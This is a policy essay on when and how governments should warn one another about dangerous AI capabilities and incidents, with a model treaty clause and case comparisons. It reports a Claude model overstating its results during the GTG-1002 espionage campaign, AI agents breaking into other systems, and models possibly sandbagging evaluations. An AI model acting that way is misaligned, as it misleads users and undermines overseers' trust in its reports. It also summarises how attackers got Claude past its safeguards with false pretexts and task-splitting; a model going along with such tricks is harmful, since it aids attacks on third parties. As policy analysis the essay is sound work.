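Because early news can spur rivals, some earlier researchers suggested holding back detailed results until deployment. Pistillo and Stix answer that safety institutes don't compete with AI companies and mostly can't punish them, so a company can share findings with one without telling its rivals. This argument was more convincing in 2024. By late 2026 it was clear that companies and governments would decide which country's institute could see which model, as the history of Anthropic's Mythos models shows.

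#### A buffer below the stopping point

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a simpler way to get early notice. Her paper imagines that the American government has taken over the development of human-level AI, and asks when the technical staff should report to the project's leaders. She recommends a "significant buffer" between the capability level that staff must report and the higher level at which work stops. Staff would also report at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever the project had increased its effective computing power by a set amount. She wants very cautious reporting thresholds until the science of evaluation improves.

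The buffer makes a warning less dramatic. If the first report comes only at the level where work must stop, everyone has to decide immediately what to do, and the developer has a strong reason to dispute the result. A report made below that level doesn't stop work, so the developer has less to lose by sending it.

The proposal concerns reports inside one government, but the same buffer could work between states. OpenAI's framework already has two levels, High and Critical, that could be used this way. The company released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, about six months before it said that Astra might be Critical, so a notice at High would have given governments that long to prepare. But later models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, were also High, so these notices would soon have become routine. A buffer needs several steps within it for recipients to see that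 the stopping point is getting closer.

### Who heard about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Governments learned about it at different times, and nearly everything they knew came from the company, according to the known accounts. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* and *Mythos, AI-ul capabil de atacuri cibernetice la scară largă, rămâne inaccesibil*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, both draw on Politico's interviews with officials at eight European cyber agencies.

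| Government | What it had by mid-April | Source |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Continuing talks about the model | Anthropic |
| United Kingdom | Access and its own test results, which it published the week after the announcement | Anthropic, then AISI's tests |
| Germany | Talks that began some weeks before the announcement, but no chance to test the model | Anthropic |
| European Commission | A regular dialogue with Anthropic; it did not say whether this covered Mythos | Unclear |
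| Seven other European states | No talks that their cyber agencies would confirm | Press and public statements |

Neither account mentions one government warning another. Britain had already acted on its findings, according to its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Its neighbours apparently read the results when AISI published them. British officials may have spoken to allies in private, but the European officials Politico interviewed did not sound as if they had been briefed.

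Foreign governments mainly wanted to check the claims themselves. A spokesman for the Dutch cyber agency said the real impact of the flaws Mythos had found was hard to verify without technical details. Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, wanted to know whether tools this powerful would reach the open market. The BSI had not tested the model, but she said its conversations with Anthropic had given it meaningful insight into how the model worked.

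The European Union lobbied for access to Mythos and eventually got some. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that in late May Anthropic proposed giving access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and that the two sides then argued over the terms for months. On 10 September, five months after the announcement, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Criminals had been using ARTEX since at least August.

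#### When a finding closes the door

The American government added to the delay. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) reports that on 12 June the government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic disputed the decision and described the trigger as a narrow way to bypass the model's safeguards. It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the measure as a Commerce Department ban on access by foreigners, which in effect forced both models off the market.

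*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the order cut off ENISA, while some early testers, including the companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the preview version. Bloomberg's account suggests that ENISA was still negotiating at that point, so it probably lost promised access rather than access it already had.

The American government responded to worries about a dangerous model by keeping it from foreigners. This may have reduced misuse, but it didn't tell other governments what to defend. Britain faced a similar barrier in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, and cites a *Financial Times* report that British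 officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American companies. A country that relies on testing models itself can lose its early warning whenever a company or a foreign government withholds access.

Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, blames the muddle in June partly on the lack of a standard process. She proposes a permanent centre where American officials and AI companies would exchange secret information, including findings about what models can do. Allies such as Britain could join later. She also points out that export control law can treat a finding about weapons as controlled information, so a company that passes one on risks civil and even criminal penalties and is safer staying silent. A duty to warn early would need to exempt the warning itself from that law.

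### A warning at 1 per cent

Astronomers solved part of the timing problem by agreeing on a threshold in advance. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a UN-endorsed group of observatories and space agencies, issues a notice when an object more than about 10 metres across has more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth.

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was between 40 and 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. By late January the estimated chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1 per cent, and on 29 January the network issued its notice, which put the figure at about 1.3 per cent. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February and had fallen to 0.004 per cent six days later.

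The chance rose because new observations narrowed down where the asteroid could be, not because anyone had made a mistake. Early observations could only show that the asteroid would be somewhere in a long strip of space on the day of the possible collision, and the Earth was inside that strip. If the Earth fills one part in 100 of the strip, the chance of a collision is 1 per cent. If new observations shorten the strip to 32 parts and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3 per cent. Once the strip shrinks so far that it no longer includes the Earth, the chance falls sharply. Even at the peak, the asteroid had about a 97 per cent chance of missing.

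If the estimates are sound, a system that warns at a 1 per cent chance of impact will raise about 99 false alarms for every real impact. Governments can tolerate that because such a notice requires little action. The notice about the asteroid mainly prompted astronomers to book more telescope time, and the space agencies' advisory group chose to wait for better data before recommending a mission to deflect it. A state that sends a first-signal warning about an AI model could similarly ask the recipient only to help test the model.

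The fixed threshold also removed most of the politics, because nobody had to decide whether asteroid 2024 YR4 was worrying enough to report or could accuse the network of timing its warning for political reasons. AI testers have no comparable probability to agree on. They could use a set score on a named test instead, but recipients would have to accept that the score is a much less reliable guide to danger than an asteroid's orbit.

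The all-clear on the asteroid came 26 days after the notice. OpenAI's Critical judgement on Astra came 25 days after its "cannot rule out" statement, so in that case the concern grew. When they issued their warnings, neither sender could have known whether later evidence would strengthen or weaken the concern.

### What a warning is worth at each date

The choice between dates for a warning depends on three quantities: how likely the danger is, how much of the harm other states could still prevent, and how much damage the warning itself would do through wasted effort, lost secrets and any encouragement to rivals. A calculation with invented numbers shows how these quantities interact.

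Suppose a dangerous model causes a loss of 100 if nobody prepares for it. Other states can avert 60 per cent of the loss if warned at the first signal, 50 per cent if warned at confirmation, and 10 per cent if warned at the deployment decision. Suppose also, as in the earlier example of 1,000 new models, that a model is 47 per cent likely to be dangerous after one positive test and 88 per cent likely after a second, independent one.

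In that example, 170 models fail the first test, and 80 of them are dangerous. A government that warns at the first signal sends 170 warnings and averts a loss of 60 in each of the 80 dangerous cases, or 4,800 in all. If each warning costs 10, the total cost is 1,700 and the net gain is 3,100, or about 18.2 per first signal.

A government that waits for the second test sends only 73 warnings, of which 64 are correct. They avert losses of 3,200 and cost 730, for a net gain of 2,470, or about 14.5 per first signal. If the government waits until the deployment decision, it learns nothing more about the danger, so it sends the same warnings at the same cost, but they avert losses of only 640.

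| When the government warns | Warnings | Loss averted | Net gain per first signal, warning costs 10 | Net gain per first signal, warning costs 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | 170 | 4,800 | 18.2 | 3.2 |
| Internal confirmation | 73 | 3,200 | 14.5 | 8.1 |
| Deployment decision | 73 | 640 | −0.5 | −7.0 |

Warning at the first signal works best when the downside of a warning is small, and waiting for confirmation works best when it is large. In both cases, waiting for deployment is worse than not warning at all. The first two options are equally good when the downside is about 16.5, or roughly a sixth of the loss.

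The drawbacks of passing on a finding depend partly on the channel the sender chooses. A confidential question to another country's safety institute, like the consultation that the health regulations allow for unclear events, has far smaller drawbacks than a message between presidents. Quiet channels therefore suit findings that are shared early.

Other changes reverse the result:

- **Slow confirmation.** When a warning costs 25, confirmation stops being the better choice if waiting for it cuts the avertable share from 60 per cent to below about 37.
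- **A second test that repeats the first one's mistakes.** With the built-in flaw from the earlier example, about 114 models fail twice instead of 73. At a cost of 25, the gain from waiting falls from 8.1 to about 2.1, and the first signal wins again.
- **A rarer danger.** If only 1 new model in 100 is dangerous, warning at the first signal loses about 5.5 per signal even at a cost of 10, while confirmation gains about 1.5. The first signal wins again only when the loss is more than about 57 times the cost of a warning. A pandemic might well be that much worse than a needless message.

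The table also gives everyone's losses equal weight, which a real government would not do. Suppose Washington gives harm abroad half the weight of the same harm at home. At a cost of 10, its net gain is about 4.1 from warning at the first signal and about 5.1 from waiting, so it prefers to wait even though the world as a whole would be better off with the early warning. Governments that expect both to send and to receive such warnings would do better to agree beforehand on when to warn than to leave the timing to the sender.

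Even the deployment decision could be the best time to warn. By then the developer has usually made the ability public, so a warning gives away almost nothing and might have almost no downside. If a warning before release has a downside of 25 and one at release has none, waiting for release is the best choice as long as other states can still avert more than about 21.5 per cent of the loss. That is plausible when a developer releases a model in stages, as OpenAI did with Astra's strongest cyber features. It is much less plausible for a model that has already escaped or been stolen.

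## What would a rule covering both look like, and how would it sort known cases?

A rule could cover both events and findings by requiring a different kind of notice for each, much as the 2001 articles on cross-border harm separate emergencies from risks found by assessment. Governments would warn one another urgently when an AI system's effects leave the test environment. They would share confirmed findings more slowly, in confidence, and only for a short list of capabilities. The clause below is one possible wording, which no government has adopted or proposed.

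A rule covering both triggers could require a party to warn the governments of affected states within 24 hours of learning that an AI system, or a person using one, has caused serious harm outside a test environment or come close to causing it. When a developer or evaluator in a party's territory confirms that a model has a capability listed in an annex, that party would confidentially inform the other parties' technical institutes within seven days, and before the developer releases the model. In the annex, the parties would agree on tests, scores and levels for three capabilities: attacking a whole computer network without human help; helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; and escaping a developer's monitoring or control. A finding would count as confirmed when the model reaches the annex score on two tests with different tasks and somebody outside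 the developer has checked the results. If the developer can neither confirm nor reject a finding within 30 days of the first result, the party would have to send the notice marked "unconfirmed", and it could choose to do so earlier. Another model from the same developer would require a new notice only if it reached a higher level in the annex. Each notice would state what happened or what the testers measured, the test conditions, the safeguards in place, the first defensive steps to take, and a contact who can answer questions, but omit anything that would help a reader repeat the attack or the result. No party could treat a developer's report as an admission of fault or disclose its trade secrets, unless the developer hid or falsified a result. The sender would correct a notice as soon as it learned of an error, review each open notice every 90 days, and give its reasons when withdrawing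 one.

### The list and the evidence

European and Chinese safety frameworks already cover all three capabilities listed in the annex, so negotiators would mostly argue about levels. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews with 66 experts about a warning system for the United States, many of whom complained independently that current definitions are too vague. One official might take a "high" danger to mean about ten expected deaths, and another 1,000 or more. O'Brien and colleagues would tie ratings to actions, as the American cyber agency CISA does when it sorts software flaws into those to track, attend to or act on. The annex could do the same, so that recipients would be asked only to watch for news at the lowest level and to start work on their defences at the highest.

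The parties need their own scores because companies change theirs. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in an automated tracker of company documents, records that Anthropic reworded CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold used to describe a model that assists moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and now describes one that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording sounds harder to meet. If a treaty had cited CB-2, its meaning would have changed without any government agreeing to it.

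The standard of proof matters just as much. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity, a level reserved for models that remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), past attacks that did severe harm all required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. OpenAI set a test and a pass mark for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was its first model to pass all three. But OpenAI considers passing them necessary, not sufficient, for a High rating, partly because its simulated networks have no defenders and fewer distractions than real ones.

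Sam Altman was less careful when he called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). On the same day, a foreign official could have read the rating as either a confirmed finding or a precaution.

The step up from the previous model may also have been small. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High, and OpenAI later explained that the model had lacked consistency. On the consistency test, which involves breaking into web applications with known flaws, the older model scored 87 per cent and the newer one 90. If OpenAI gave both models the same 34 challenges three times each, the gap is about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance. The two models were level on the hacking puzzles. A rule that relied on OpenAI's pass marks alone might therefore, by chance, have required a warning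 about one model and not the other.

To reduce that risk, the model clause requires a second test with different tasks and an outside check. Its 30-day limit addresses the opposite risk, that a developer required to report only confirmed findings could leave a rating at "cannot rule out" indefinitely. The developer has already switched on its safeguards and gains nothing by settling the question. Under the limit, OpenAI would have had to settle the rating of GPT-5.3-Codex by 7 March at the latest, or its government would have sent an unconfirmed notice.

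### The clock

O'Brien and colleagues cite two American deadlines for reporting cyber incidents, 72 hours for operators of critical infrastructure under a 2022 law and one hour for federal agencies. The model clause's 24 hours start when the government learns of an event, so each party would also need a domestic law requiring developers to report events to its government, perhaps within another 24 hours.

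Those two deadlines would have cut the time OpenAI took to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in from 29 days to two. They would have made no difference in the Hugging Face case after 20 July, because OpenAI told the victim on the day it identified its own agents.

The clock for findings works less well. For GPT-6 Astra, it would have guaranteed other governments only the two days between confirmation and release. Negotiators could require 14 days between notice and release, which would have delayed Astra until 15 September. But the rule would then govern releases as well as warnings, and governments and developers would probably resist that. The clause instead lets a party send an early notice marked "unconfirmed", which the American government could have done on 7 August.

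### Who receives a warning, and what it contains

The proposal by O'Brien and colleagues has the most detailed account of routing, though it covers only American companies, law and agencies. "Dual-use" here means that an ability can serve both attack and defence. Their system has three roles:

- **Finders** discover the ability. They include developers' staff, outside evaluators, government testers and independent researchers.
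- **A coordinator**, preferably a government office, collects the reports, sorts them and passes on the important ones.
- **Defenders** act on them. They include government agencies, AI companies and firms such as DNA suppliers.

They illustrate it with an invented case. Partway through training, a developer finds that a model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure, and tells the coordinator. The coordinator informs CISA, which checks the result and alerts the National Security Council. The developer tightens its security, and then agencies use the model to find and repair weaknesses. A year later a hostile state builds a similar model, and its attacks achieve little. The good outcome is assumed, but the case shows why they want abilities reported as well as incidents. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) argue in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National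 Security*, a shorter version of the proposal, that incident reports cannot prevent the worst incidents.

The coordinator would have 15 staff and an annual budget of about $8 million, and would handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year, mostly from five to ten companies. Few of those reports would need to go abroad, so a domestic office like this could keep weak findings from filling up an interstate channel. But the proposal relied partly on a reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

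A report to the coordinator would identify the developer and the model, give the results of all dangerous capability evaluations, and describe the safeguards and the plan for responding to an incident. It would also describe the computing power used for training, including the chips and their location. O'Brien and colleagues would leave out the model's architecture, its training data and the techniques used to train and refine it, because thieves could use these to build a competing system.

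#### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information by audience. The industry body drew up three tiers from discussions with experts, for biology tests only:

| Audience | What developers should share |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, the general method, who took part, the models tested, the main findings, the limitations |
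| Trusted networks, such as relevant government agencies, researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, how the testers improved the model's performance |
| Only those responsible for the safeguards | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private test sets |

Some items move to a more restricted tier if the result is alarming. For example, the name of the tested model is normally public, but developers should withhold it if the tests reveal a weakness that could greatly increase biological risk. If a model crosses a capability threshold, researchers may decide to publish only general information, such as the overall risk level.

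This is sensible for the public, but it would work badly for warnings between governments if a foreign ministry received only the public tier, because the ministry would learn less about worse findings. Defensive advice could fill the gap. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' invented cases, an AI tool designs pathogens that DNA suppliers fail to recognise because their screening looks for similarity to known ones. A government could warn foreign suppliers that this kind of screening is no longer enough without naming a pathogen or describing a design. The advice would still help an attacker, which is a reason to send it in confidence.

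#### When the recipient is a rival

O'Brien and colleagues' system works only if hostile actors either do not know that the ability exists or have no access to a model that has it. Warning a rival state gives up the first condition, so the sender has to be confident of the second. It is therefore safer to warn a rival about a well-guarded model than about one whose developer has weak security, although the weakly guarded model is the greater danger to everyone.

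A rival also can't use the model to repair its own networks, as American agencies do in the invented case. It needs more specific advice than a domestic agency would, and it is the recipient that the sender least wants to give details to. A notice to a rival might therefore differ from other notices in this way:

| Information | Own government | Ally's technical institute | Rival's technical institute |
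|---|---|---|---|
| Type of ability and test conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes, in general terms |
| Name of the model | Yes | Yes | Only if already public |
| Detailed methods and threat model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computing power and its location | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Defensive steps | Yes | Yes | Yes, in as much detail as is safe |
| Architecture and training techniques | No | No | No |

Politics would affect both whether a government sends a notice and what the notice contains. O'Brien and colleagues list several ways a government might respond to a dangerous ability, including telling partners such as the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, giving other states credible signals that it will not use the ability as a weapon, and tightening export controls. Beijing would have little reason to tell Washington about a finding that might justify further limits on China's access to chips. The parties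 could agree not to use a notice as grounds for new controls, but that promise would be hard to enforce because the recipient could cite another reason.

Urgent notices should go to a contact point staffed at all hours, and findings should go to a technical institute whose staff can read the test conditions before a minister sees the headline.

### Protection and correction

O'Brien and colleagues note that companies may stay silent to avoid leaking trade secrets, damaging their reputation or getting into trouble with regulators. A tester whose prompt leads a model to work out classified information about nuclear weapons might even commit a crime under American secrecy laws, although how those laws would apply is an open legal question. O'Brien and colleagues would exempt trade secrets in the reports from freedom-of-information requests and protect whistleblowers, many of whom have signed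 non-disclosure agreements. They also want penalties for failing to report on time or reporting falsely, and a way to check that reports are complete.

The model clause protects the report but not the conduct behind it. Under it, OpenAI could not have escaped responsibility for the Medicare break-in by reporting it promptly, but nobody could have used the email as a confession. A broader immunity would encourage more reports, but it would also let a company avoid the consequences of careless testing by sending a quick message.

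Corrections are necessary because early accounts often contain mistakes, as OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face attack did. Every government that received the first version should receive the corrected one through the same channel. Developers may also resolve part of a problem. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has deactivated the unnamed model that played a key role in the attack, which would justify closing the part of a notice about that model, but not the part about GPT-5.6 Sol.

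A sender should be slower to withdraw a finding than to correct a fact. If a test's answers turn out to have leaked, the sender has a good reason to withdraw the finding. A failed attempt to repeat the result is a weaker reason, because a model can deliberately underperform. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could share a model's specific weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. The same timetable could determine when a government may publish a closed notice.

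### The GTG-1002 campaign

The GTG-1002 espionage campaign is the clearest case of harm in the comparison below. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company detected it in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

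People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. Claude did the rest, which Anthropic estimates at 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The attackers got past its training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and by splitting the operation into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

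Anthropic spent ten days investigating, closed the accounts, and told the authorities and affected organisations. It announced the campaign on 13 November, about two months after detecting it. Under the model clause, a government that learned of it from Anthropic would have had 24 hours to warn the countries with victims.

The clause doesn't require the United States to warn every party. If it did, the United States would have had to warn China, in effect telling the suspected attacker that it had been caught. Beijing could also have rejected the warning as an accusation, because Anthropic's report doesn't give the evidence for its attribution. The victims' governments had the most use for a warning, because they could look for the same intruders.

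### Seven cases under four rules

The table shows whether each of four possible rules would require one government to warn at least one other in a given case. The chemical and biological case is Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic treats as having CB-1 capabilities, meaning help with known weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities. The results would be the same for its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, if it had the same ratings.

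| Case | Harm only | Harm and near misses | Harm, near misses and confirmed findings | Any first signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 campaign | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hugging Face attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Medicare portal | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | No | Yes, on 1 September | Yes, on 7 August |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, rated High as a precaution | No | No | Doubtful | Yes |
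| Claude Opus 5, chemical and biological rating | No | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| **Clear warnings** | **2** | **3** | **5** | **7** |
| **Warnings if the doubtful cases count** | **3** | **3** | **7** | **7** |

The Medicare case might not meet a harm trigger, because the agent copied only aggregated statistics and internal files. An official could count the break-in itself as a harm, or could say that nobody was harmed. A rule that also covered near misses would include the case, because an agent that could read internal files on a health server might have reached something worse.

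The Hugging Face attack also requires a judgement call, since an American company's agents attacked another American company. It counts under this rule because developers in many countries rely on the site. A rule that covered only direct damage to foreign systems might have excluded it.

Claude Mythos Preview counts as confirmed only on a fairly generous reading of the April evidence. It completed one of AISI's two simulated attacks that month, so its confirmation depends partly on Anthropic's own tests. A newer version completed both in May, which would have removed the doubt.

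Astra and the Hugging Face attack would each produce a different kind of notice, although both involve hacking by OpenAI models in the same summer. Astra took no part in the attack, and OpenAI treated the two as separate developments in its August statement.

The model clause would have produced three urgent warnings about the events and three confidential ones about Mythos Preview, Astra and GPT-5.3-Codex. The GPT-5.3-Codex warning would have been unconfirmed and would have come a month after the model's release. The clause would have required no new notice about Opus 5 if one about Mythos Preview had already covered Anthropic's CB-1 rating.

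#### Fewer warnings for Beijing

Over this period, a harm trigger would have produced at most one warning on the channel between Washington and Beijing, an American one about the Hugging Face attack. A warning about GTG-1002 would have gone to the victims' governments, and one about Medicare would have gone to Australia. Including confirmed findings would have added two warnings to the channel, about Mythos Preview and Astra. But AISI and OpenAI had published the main facts about both models, so these warnings would have been useful only if they included defensive advice that the public statements lacked.

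These numbers are small partly because all seven cases chosen are well known. Even a harm trigger could produce far more warnings if it had no test of severity. Malpedia, a German catalogue of malicious software, lists Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse in its entry for *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and tags the report with 37 groups. Many of them may have done little damage, but a rule that covered every harmful use would require checking each one. A rule covering any first signal would produce many more than seven warnings, because most early results never become public.

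### Why precautionary classifications change the count

If the doubtful cases count, a rule limited to confirmed findings yields the same seven warnings as a rule that covers any first signal. Both of those cases turn on whether "we are treating this model as dangerous" means the same as "we have found that it is". Developers use the first phrase often:

| Model and danger | What the developer concluded | Did the developer later confirm it? |
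|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, weapons | Could not clearly rule out that it had reached the threshold | Not on the published record cited here |
| Claude Opus 4.1, weapons | Kept the same protections as a precaution | Not on the published record cited here |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, hacking | Could not rule out High | No definitive evidence at release |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, biology | Treated as High, like other recent OpenAI models | No firm finding at release |
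| Claude Mythos Preview, known weapons | Threshold likely crossed | Close to a confirmed finding |
| Claude Mythos 5, known weapons | Treated as having the ability | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 5, known weapons | Treated as having the ability | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra, hacking | Could not rule out Critical | Yes, 25 days later |

The entry for Opus 4.1 comes from Anthropic's system card, and the one for Mythos Preview comes from *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's documents. These seven models would produce eight notices if every rating in the table counted as a finding, but only one, or two with Mythos Preview, if only firm confirmations counted. The list is incomplete, since SiliconANGLE reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and a few earlier OpenAI models were also rated High.

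The clause's paragraph on later models reduces the eight to four, one for Anthropic's weapons rating and three for OpenAI (High in biology, High in hacking and Critical in hacking). There would be a fifth if the CB-1 threshold in Anthropic's 2026 documents counted as a new level. Even this count assumes that developers would keep classifying models as they do now.

A precautionary rating currently requires a developer to add some safeguards and slightly inconveniences its customers. If it also led to a message to a rival government, the developer would have a reason to say that the model had not crossed the threshold. Borderline cases leave room for this. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A company under pressure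 to avoid a notice could keep the same rating and leave out the qualification.

Outsiders would struggle to challenge it. According to a review by MCNAIR of the public evidence on a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's CB-2 assessment depends on tests that need a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. Some experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted want developers to be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability than when they report that it has one. The clause could therefore extend the outside check to any negative rating that the developer itself describes as close.
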